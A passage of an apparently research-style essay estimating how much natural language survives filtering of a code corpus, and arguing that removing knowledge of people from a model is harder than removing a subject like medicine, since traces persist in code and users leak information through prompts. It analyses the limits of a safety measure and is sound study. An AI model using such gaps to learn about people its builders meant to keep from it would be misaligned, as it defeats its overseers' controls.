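Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens and a fifth of it is natural language, which is about the share in StarCoder's training data. A filter that catches 99% of the natural language leaves

0.2 × 1 trillion × 0.01 = 2 billion tokens

The BabyLM challenge, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, limits training data to 100 million words, chosen to approximate how much language a child encounters by early adolescence. If an English word takes about 1.3 tokens on average, 2 billion tokens are roughly 1.5 billion words, or 15 times that limit.

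To leave only 100 million words, or 130 million tokens, the filter would have to catch more than 99.93% of the natural language. A second filter helps only if it catches text that the first one misses. If it independently caught 99% of what the first one missed, 20 million tokens would remain. But if half of the missed text is something neither filter can detect, such as short error messages inside programs, slightly more than a billion tokens would remain.

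The comparison with a child is unfair in that children hear people talk about people, while the leftovers in a code corpus would mostly be scattered remarks about software. A model might learn less about human life from 1.5 billion words of such remarks than from a much smaller collection of novels. But scattered text can still teach a model a lot. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

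Selective gradient masking could reduce how much a model learns from the 2 billion missed tokens. If the leakage were 0.7%, as in the Spanish experiment, the model would learn as much from them as it normally would from about 13 million tokens, or 10 million words. That is a big assumption, since the experiment used a model with 64 million parameters and a language that is easy to tell apart from English. The builder would also have to train on the natural language instead of deleting it, and trust that the reserved part of the network had absorbed what the model learned about people.

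### Why one subject is easier to remove than humanity

A subject such as medicine has its own vocabulary, and O'Brien and colleagues could approve over 90% of their documents just by looking for suspicious words. A similar list for people could start with "person", "sorry" and "Monday", but no list of words would flag the test `hour < 9` in a booking program or a doorway 2,032 millimetres high. The calculation above counts only natural language, so it leaves out these traces of people. Redacting names and renaming variables doesn't remove them.

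Subjects also have boundaries, though blurred ones. When Shilov and colleagues dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well as biology, their model learned less biology but also got worse at the neighboring subjects. Human traces appear in every subject, so removing what reveals people also removes some of the engineering, as with the time limits in the pump script.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small subset of documents, and poorly for broad tendencies such as rudeness. Much of what a corpus reveals about people is factual, but it is spread across many documents. For example, traces of working hours appear in programs, air measurements and seismic records. A model may be able to combine such hints, much as fine-tuned models identified an unnamed city from its distances to other cities.

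It is also harder to check whether removal worked for knowledge of people than for medicine, because there is no agreed exam on people. A model that fails medical exams while passing others probably doesn't know much medicine.

Finally, people would supply some of the missing information whenever they used the system. A model without medical knowledge can answer questions about bridges for years without anyone showing it a medical text, but every request to a model without knowledge of people is evidence of what somebody wants. Levine and colleagues found that talkie, a model trained almost entirely on text from before digital computers, could write very simple programs when given a few examples in its prompt. A much stronger system might learn about its users in the same way, from their questions, corrections and complaints.
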